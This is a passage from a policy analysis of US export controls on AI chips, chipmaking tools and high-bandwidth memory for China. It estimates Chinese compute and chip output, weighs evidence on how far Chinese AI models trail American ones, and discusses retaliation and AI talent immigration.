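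The main gap is that a Chinese company can buy an older immersion machine for ordinary chips and later use it for advanced ones. SMIC, China's largest foundry, used immersion machines to make the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone in 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that a newer Huawei phone had a chip made with a denser SMIC process, though one still well behind TSMC's 5-nanometre process. China is also trying to build its own machines. Reuters reported that month that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

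### Etching, deposition and inspection

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead in etching and deposition. KLA leads in inspection, though Japan's Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec are strong in parts of that market. BIS requires licences for listed tools, and for almost any other item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knows it will help make "advanced-node" chips in China. Such chips include logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and dense DRAM, the working memory from which HBM is made.

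An exception in the December 2024 rules lets American toolmakers make limited exports to some less advanced factories under strict conditions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The weakness is that many etching and deposition tools work equally well on old and new chips, so the control depends on how the factory uses them after delivery. Limits on sales to known buyers are easier to enforce. In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC that it had routed through South Korea.

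Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition, where Naura and AMEC sell tools that Chinese factories use in volume. Chinese inspection tools lag further behind. According to Reuters, Beijing has told chipmakers that at least half the equipment in new production lines must be Chinese. That rule would sustain demand for Naura's and AMEC's tools even if the United States lifted its export controls.

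### Parts and servicing

A lithography machine contains many thousands of parts, including mirrors and lenses from Zeiss in Germany and light sources that an ASML subsidiary builds in San Diego. Etching tools need valves, pumps and ceramic parts from dozens of American, European and Japanese firms. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help install or repair machines at advanced Chinese plants, whoever made them. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA pulled their engineers out within days. BIS also restricts parts for Chinese companies that are developing their own chipmaking tools.

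Dutch and Japanese law places no equivalent ban on their citizens, so a Dutch engineer can often maintain equipment that an American may not service. The gap is even larger for parts, because many are ordinary industrial goods with several suppliers, and a licensing officer cannot easily tell whether a vacuum valve will go into a medical device or a copy of a Lam etcher. Cutting off service would limit China's production sooner than any other equipment control because it affects machines already in use, though factories with spare parts and experienced engineers could keep running for some time.

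### What the December 2024 rule added

BIS had long relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to control chipmaking machines made in their countries. In December 2024 it created two direct product rules that can cover a foreign machine just because it contains a chip made with American technology, as practically every modern machine does. One rule applies to listed equipment bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries. The other applies to a wider range of equipment for companies with a "footnote 5" on the Entity List, mainly chip factories and toolmakers that BIS had linked to advanced production.

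BIS then exempted equipment shipped from 33 countries, most of them American allies. The list included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The rule therefore stopped toolmakers from avoiding American controls by building machines in Southeast Asia, while leaving the Dutch and Japanese governments to regulate what ASML and Tokyo Electron exported from home. It also showed both governments that Washington had a legal way to regulate those exports itself.

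Smaller changes closed loopholes. A software key that unlocks a controlled tool now needs the same licence as the tool, so a company cannot ship locked software and activate it later without one. BIS also listed eight new warning signs that exporters must check for before shipping.

### High-bandwidth memory

The same rule required licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the bandwidth limit at two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory stack, which every type of HBM then in production exceeded. Chinese companies had been expecting the rule for months, and BIS delayed the compliance date until 31 December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 11 million stacks from Samsung before sales stopped.

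The rule did not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that intermediaries were using weak solder to attach Samsung's HBM to cheap processors, shipping the packages to China and removing the memory there. Each H200 sold to China also contains six stacks of HBM, but removing them would not make sense because the whole chip is worth more.

China's other option is to make HBM itself. BIS did not include CXMT, China's leading DRAM company, among the 140 entities it added to the Entity List that December. The end-use rule already restricted American tools for CXMT's advanced plants, but the company could still buy many machines from Japan and Europe. Its omission made the memory control much weaker than it looked, because CXMT was the Chinese company best placed to replace Korean HBM.

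### Where Dutch and Japanese rules differ

The Biden administration reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023 on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Neither country's rules named China. The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection tools to its controls in April 2025.

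Japan and the Netherlands mainly control exports of listed machines. The United States also controls who receives a machine and what it will make. If a Chinese factory is on the Entity List, Lam needs a licence to sell it an unlisted etcher, but Tokyo Electron may be free to sell it a similar one from Japan. The House select committee found that Japanese and Dutch companies had sold to Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. In such cases, the American company loses the order and China still gets the machine.

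### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, is meant to force this alignment. It would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by law. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the direct product rule to their companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains. The bill would also restrict support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

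The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. The bill's supporters say current policy "puts American companies last", in the words of a statement in the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

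The Dutch government has campaigned against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Both remarks appear in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state-media article that plays up the dispute. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

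On 8 December IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might slip to 2027. But negotiators included it in the text of the defence bill they released late that day. Techkoll reported that this text also puts pressure on allies to stop maintaining machines in Chinese chip factories. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December, when it was already late to change the bill.

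Washington has leverage because ASML cannot easily replace its San Diego light sources. But the Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China for years, and that matters more than anything the bill would add. If the Dutch conclude that cooperating invites further demands, the United States could lose more than it gains. The Netherlands also has to worry about China, which in October 2025 blocked exports from the Chinese plant of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers soon ran short of parts.

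A statute would be hard to reverse. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls it "almost immutable" compared with rules that an administration can change at will. A president could then not relax controls when a dispute with an ally made it sensible. But a statute might also reassure the Dutch and Japanese, who would otherwise risk giving up Chinese sales and then seeing Washington trade away its own controls, as it did with the Affiliates Rule in 2025.

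### How TSMC-made chips reached Huawei

Equipment controls do not help if a Chinese company can have its chips made abroad. Huawei has been unable to order advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. TSMC traced the design to Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered matching dies, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

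Gregory Allen of CSIS put the number of dies at more than two million, and Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, put it at nearly three million. Huawei's later 910C chip contains two of these dies. If a quarter of the chips failed during packaging, as Allen reported, three million dies would make about 1.1 million 910Cs. The failure to check one customer may therefore have given Huawei more than a year's supply of AI chips.

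The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a data-centre AI chip that needs a licence. At first there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorized" while BIS considers its application.
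- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the transistor count.

The exporter estimates the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the process by the total area of the dies. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the 30-billion-transistor limit allows about 333 square millimetres of silicon. An Ascend 910B die measures about 665 square millimetres, twice that area. Splitting the die in two would not bring the chip under the limit if both halves went into one package, because the rule counts every transistor in the package. Phone processors usually fall well below the limit.

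### The November 2026 change to the foundry rule

Chinese firms could still use front companies to get around the rule. A firm could set up a design house in Malaysia, keep each chip under 30 billion transistors and have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make it without BIS examining the designer. In November 2026 a new BIS rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers in China, Russia and the other countries that already needed licences for AI chips, and in five countries it added to that group, including Malaysia. The location of the designer's ultimate parent also counts, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper.

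Designers in those places must now rely on BIS approval or authorization. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that authorized designer status excludes any company based in an arms-embargoed country or with a parent there, which rules out Chinese companies. Authorized designers must also give the foundry information about their business, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. Many designers in partner countries have held this status without applying for approval, but a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) ends that after 31 December 2026. From then on, a designer has the status for only 180 days from the date it applies.

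The change lets BIS make the decision instead of a foundry that wants the order. It burdens small designers in Southeast Asia, which may need American approval for car or camera chips that nobody would use to train AI. 이 reports that Korean companies also expect to lose business, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean. A front company in Taiwan or Japan can still use the transistor count if its Chinese owners stay hidden, but only for fairly small chips, so it could not repeat Sophgo's order.

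### How many AI chips China can make

SMIC does not publish figures for its advanced production. Allen wrote in March 2025 that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of that year, and that its yield, the share of Ascend dies that worked, was only about 20%. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that the yield had risen from about 20% to nearly 40%.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary even more. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at around 800,000. Much of the difference probably comes from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, which SemiAnalysis counted. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips.

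High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 950, would use HBM of its own design from early 2026, but did not say who would manufacture the memory.

These figures are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose SMIC gives Huawei 5,000 wafers a month for the 910C, a tenth of the capacity Allen described. About 80 dies of 665 square millimetres fit on a wafer. If 40% of them work, each chip needs two, and 75% of the chips survive packaging, a year's output is:

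5,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.40 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 720,000 chips

Each 910C also needs eight HBM stacks, and the stacks on chips that fail in packaging are lost, so the 720,000 chips would take about 7.7 million stacks. The table shows estimates with one or two assumptions changed at a time.

| Case | Wafers a month | Yield | HBM stacks available | 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5,000 | 40% | Enough | 720,000 |
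| Poor yield | 5,000 | 20% | Enough | 360,000 |
| Good yield | 5,000 | 60% | Enough | 1,080,000 |
| More wafers | 20,000 | 40% | Enough | 2,880,000 |
| Scarce memory | 5,000 | 40% | 2 million | 187,500 |
| More wafers, scarce memory | 20,000 | 40% | 2 million | 187,500 |

As long as Huawei has enough memory, estimates of its AI chip output depend most on how many wafers SMIC is assumed to give it. Analysts know little about this number because SMIC uses the same production lines to make phone processors and chips for other companies. Yield gets more attention but affects the estimates less. Once memory runs short, neither better yield nor four times as many wafers would produce more chips.

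Huawei's stock of 11 million Samsung stacks would last about 17 months at the rate in the starting case. To keep production at 720,000 after that, CXMT would have to make nearly four times as many stacks as SemiAnalysis expected. For the next year or two, tighter controls on HBM and the tools for making it would probably limit Chinese output more than another restriction on lithography, which has taken up most of the argument with the Dutch.

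## Judging whether the chip controls work

A chip control works if China ends up with less AI computing power, or weaker AI, than it would have had without the control. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's chips as fast as Microsoft and Google did, or the Chinese government might have steered those companies to Huawei anyway.

Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect, because they began at almost the same time as an enormous boom in American spending on chips. BIS issued its first rule on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. Researchers usually compare a country subject to a policy with a similar one that isn't, but no other country resembles China closely enough.

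### Matching the evidence to the goal

The chip controls mainly serve two of the goals of AI leadership, denial and a lead in capability, so the figures that matter most are China's compute and the gap between the best American and Chinese models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI, not semiconductors. On that view, Huawei's growing sales don't mean the controls have failed, as long as Chinese developers remain short of compute. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that constraints on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on things other than model quality at the frontier. If a company gives up on the frontier and puts cheap AI into factories instead, the gap in capability grows, but China may be no worse off.

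### Where the world's AI compute is

Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. About 72% of the compute ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The ratio alone does not show that the controls caused the shortage. All other countries together have the remaining 18%, and the richest of them could buy almost any chip they wanted throughout this period. Money explains part of the difference. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in the latest Stanford AI Index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures exclude state funds and large companies' spending from their own revenue, but they suggest that China would have bought fewer chips than the United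 States even without the controls.

China's true share is also uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing systems as a lower bound, because researchers can verify only some of the systems. Customs records miss many smuggled chips, and a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. One researcher estimates that Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips and chips that evaded the rules each provide roughly a third of the compute inside China, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast.

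ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers convert chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. This counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, although its faster memory lets it serve a single user more quickly than an H100 can. China bought many H20s, so the usual figures probably understate its capacity to run trained models.

Chip prices would be a more direct test. If the controls made no difference, an H100 would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in Dallas, and any premium shows how much extra Chinese buyers will pay to get around the rules. EconoTimes reports that prices of controlled chips in China have risen while smuggling seems to have declined since mid-2025. Both trends are consistent with tighter supply, but growing demand would also raise prices, and smugglers may have become better at avoiding detection.

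### How far behind Chinese models are

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its parent agency, NIST, says Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

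CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then put the models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek V4 solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of them. The closest American match for DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

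The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and has not published, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked only about two months behind. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate the best models.

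CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, so it may have an interest in the result. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model correctly. CAISI's numbers deserve more trust than DeepSeek's, mainly because CAISI used unpublished tests.

Later evaluations found smaller gaps. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its hacking skills matched those of a Claude model from February. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares another Chinese open-weight model with an American one on simulated computer networks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released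 Mythos 5. AISI had estimated the lag of open-weight models in hacking at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Americans built every model at the frontier of that index. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but on this index it did not. Its larger argument was that total compute would matter more than a brief tie on benchmarks, because a country needs chips to run models as well as train them.

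Chinese models look stronger when judged by users' preferences. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In the same month, CAISI and AISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 57%. Both results can be right, because most people ask questions that many models now answer well, which makes their votes a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks.

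The gap in months has neither closed nor clearly widened since 2023. The gap in ability can grow even while the gap in months stays constant, because models improve more in seven months when progress is faster. American companies also keep some of their strongest models private for a time, so public releases may understate their lead.

### What Chinese companies report about shortages

In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less compute. The next month, Lin Junyang, then the head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that other Chinese executives made similarly modest forecasts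 because of the compute gap.

Two days after BIS released its remote-access rule in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company faced limits on both the chips it rented and those it owned. He said training would suffer and the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reported that Lau expected domestic suppliers to catch up.

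Companies have legal reasons not to mislead investors, so this is better evidence than a remark in an interview. But Lau was making a forecast. Operators still had until February to obtain licences, so the rule had barely begun to affect Tencent's supply. A blogger's account of the call, *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), adds that the company saw no immediate effect on running its models or on cloud revenue. Tencent had begun to rent out chips, which helped raise its cloud growth from 21% to 35%. Those chips may have been no use for training Hunyuan, but if Tencent had chips to spare, it was short of particular hardware and not of compute in general.

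EconoTimes reported that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth over the following year and a return to its previous pace in 2028, and that Z.ai had postponed its next model. Executives can blame US controls for delays that have other causes. That is less likely when three companies report trouble in the same month, though all three were reacting to the same news.

### Models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek prepared V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as on Nvidia's. China could escape much of the effect of the controls if its own chips could both train and run its models. Running a finished model is easier than training one, which needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on hand, but had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

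Chinese chips have since advanced. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are starting to train some. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for part of its training, and Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported training a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines how plausible Meituan's claim is and discusses leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's hardware.

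Software remains a serious obstacle to training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented. It predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years but will train on Chinese ones, at extra cost, when they have to. CAISI's results don't show how large that cost is, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia hardware. A company that trained on Chinese chips could show it by publishing how many it used, how long training took and how often the system failed.

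### Efficiency, distillation and delay

The United States has about seven times China's compute, but its models are only about seven months ahead. Better algorithms help explain this. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Frontier developers have also been increasing their training compute by four to five times a year.

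Suppose both trends continue in both countries, and a Chinese laboratory always has a seventh of its American rival's compute. The combined effect of more chips and better algorithms is growth of about 2.8 × 4.5, or 12.7 times a year. The Chinese laboratory reaches the American level after:

12 × ln 7 ÷ ln 12.7 ≈ 9 months

On the same assumptions, halving China's compute again would add only about three months. A country's total compute is a poor guide to what one laboratory uses for one model, so the close match with the measured gap is partly luck. But the calculation shows how the controls could deprive China of many chips and still delay its best laboratories by only a few months.

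The controls may have encouraged efficiency, since Chinese engineers had to make do with fewer chips and slower connections between them. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But the shortage does not give Chinese developers a lasting advantage, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and American laboratories can use them on far more chips.

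Distillation also makes the gap in models smaller than the gap in compute. A joint report by House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, less than 0.2% of a training run of 20 trillion tokens. That much text is enough to improve a model in the last stages of training, but it doesn't replace the compute for the main run.

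Copying American models may explain why some Chinese models do well on ordinary questions and badly on the hardest ones, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests for Kimi K3. If so, public tests overstate what Chinese laboratories can do alone, and their models would fall further behind if American companies stopped the copying. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from copying, and members of Congress who want tighter controls have a reason to choose a high estimate.

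Controls also take time to have an effect. Chinese laboratories could still use the H800s and H20s they had bought legally, so tests of their models from 2024 and 2025 measured the effect of incomplete controls. If the rule on rented chips slows training in 2027, the first models to show it will probably appear late that year. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which had little reason to exaggerate the effect.

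### What the controls have cost American firms

The best-known economic study is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and colleagues. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other firms. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than the market's movements would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their bank lending, profits and employment also fell. Many stopped dealing with other Chinese customers, including ones the rules did not cover, and the study found no sign that new customers in the United States or allied countries had replaced them.

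This design is good at isolating what investors expected when a control was introduced, but it can't show whether they were right. The study covers suppliers of many technologies besides AI chips, and it doesn't estimate the value of what the United States gained in security.

Even the controls' cost to Nvidia is hard to measure from its accounts. Revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022, before the controls, to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, but fell from 26% to 13% of the company's total. These figures can be used to argue either that the controls hurt Nvidia or that they didn't. Neither figure shows what Nvidia would have sold without controls, because American orders were growing so quickly.

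The H20 is a clearer case because the government stopped its sale suddenly. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that its H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1% from the previous quarter and was 50% higher than a year before. Other customers were buying so much that the loss barely changed the total. In a weaker market, the same control would cost Nvidia far more and leave it with less to spend on its next chip.

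### How China has retaliated

China's strongest leverage is its control of raw materials. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and most of its gallium, a metal used in some chips. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 hurt more. Beijing imposed them in response to Trump's tariffs, and within weeks a magnet shortage forced Ford to halt production at a Chicago factory. On 9 October, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced that even foreign-made goods could need its permission if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of their value, which was in effect its own foreign direct product rule. The two governments suspended the October measures and the Affiliates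 Rule in a truce the following month.

Retaliation therefore weakened American export controls directly, but it has limits. China did not get BIS to withdraw the main controls on chips or memory, and the Trump administration issued the remote-access rule just days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. EconoTimes reported that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought China might respond with rare earths or sanctions on companies that depend on Chinese suppliers, but also saw an extension on rare earths as a possible gesture of goodwill. China's leverage over rare earths shrinks as other countries open mines and refineries, which takes years, so China has a reason to use it soon or trade it for something.

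In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt. The proposal shows that Beijing now thinks it has AI worth keeping from others, but it is much weaker retaliation than the rare-earth rules because the United States buys little that the draft would restrict. It could even slow Chinese companies that want to run their models in foreign data centres.

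### Two readings of the same facts

Supporters of the controls think they hold China back where compute matters most. They can point to the seven-to-one ratio, the delays at Tencent and Z.ai, and Huawei's small output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also still smuggle and rent American chips despite the cost and risk, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei could supply them.

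Critics think the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI compute after H20 sales stopped, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Alibaba plans to train on Chinese chips, and Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could not easily win such orders while Nvidia was free to compete. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Tencent's president gave a quite different account in 2026, which is more credible because Tencent buys chips.

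Both readings can be right, because the chip shortage that slows Chinese AI also brings Huawei orders. Beijing has also protected the domestic market by restricting purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, so lifting the American controls might not have brought Nvidia's Chinese customers back.

The disagreement is really about the years around 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more compute the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use, under two American policies and two outcomes for China's chip industry:

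| American policy | China expands chipmaking successfully | China fails to expand it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled sales and rental | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict enforcement looks better in both columns. But the critics believe that strict enforcement would make China's expansion succeed. If they are right, the choice is between strict enforcement with a strong Chinese industry and controlled sales with a weak one, and the United States would have five times China's compute either way. The main reason to doubt the critics is the controls on chipmaking machines and memory.

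Rhodium expects strict enforcement to raise the American advantage from six times to 12 times in 2027, well before a Chinese chip industry could make up the difference. That early advantage matters most if AI is about to speed up its own development. On the evidence so far, the controls limit China's compute but have not stopped its laboratories from following closely. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips in 2027, and no more than six months behind the Americans, would be strong evidence for critics of the controls. Supporters would have a better case if the gap on unpublished tests were more than a year.

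| Indicator | Latest value | What it suggests | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | China is short of compute, only partly because of the controls | Fair, but it misses rented chips and many smuggled ones |
| Lag of the best Chinese models | Seven months on average since 2023; about four to eight in tests during 2026 | The controls have not stopped China from following closely | Fair on unpublished tests, poor on public ones |
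| Users' votes on Arena | Kimi K3 level with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 | Chinese models are good enough for most everyday use | Good for preferences, poor for the hardest tasks |
| Chinese companies' statements | Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai expected delays or slower growth in November 2026 | The rule on rented chips is likely to slow training | Fair, but these are mostly forecasts |
| Prices of controlled chips in China | Rising | Supply is tighter | Poor, because demand is rising too |
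| Huawei's output of compute | Under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 | The protected market has not yet produced an equal | Fair, with great uncertainty about memory |
| Training on Chinese chips | Partial at DeepSeek, planned at Alibaba | Dependence on Nvidia is weakening | Poor until companies publish details |
| China's share of Nvidia's revenue | 13% in the year to January 2025, down from 26% three years earlier | Nvidia depends less on China | Good for the share, poor for the cause |

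## Attracting and keeping foreign AI talent

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips, partly because their researchers keep finding more efficient methods. American laboratories depend just as much on their researchers, many of whom grew up abroad, often in China. Biden treated their entry as a matter of national security and tried to make it easier. Trump has tried to make the main work visa much more expensive, but his changes to its lottery favour well-paid AI researchers.

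### How much American AI depends on immigrants

MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that has since closed, studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It used the country of each researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States. The data predate ChatGPT and miss company researchers who do not publish, but no later survey covers the field as well.

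The National Foundation for American Policy, which favours more immigration, reported in 2023 that foreign students made up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related subjects. It also found that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies (65%) had at least one immigrant founder. A 2025 count by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the share at 60%. These counts slightly overstate immigrants' role, because they include companies where only one of four founders is an immigrant. The graduate-student figure matters more to policy, since most of the next generation of researchers will need a visa to stay.

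### Biden's visa orders and what replaced them

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI experts and clarify the rules for people of extraordinary ability. In December 2024, the State Department removed China and India from a list under which many exchange visitors had to go home for two years before they could settle in the United States.

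In NSM-25, Biden went further and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use "all available legal authorities" to bring in people skilled in AI and chip design. His national security adviser had 90 days to gather the agencies and look for ways to speed up visas for people who work with sensitive technologies. One option was to narrow the criteria for a security advisory opinion, an extra check in which a consulate refers a visa application to Washington. The 90 days ended on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office. Congress sets the number of visas, so neither text could raise it.

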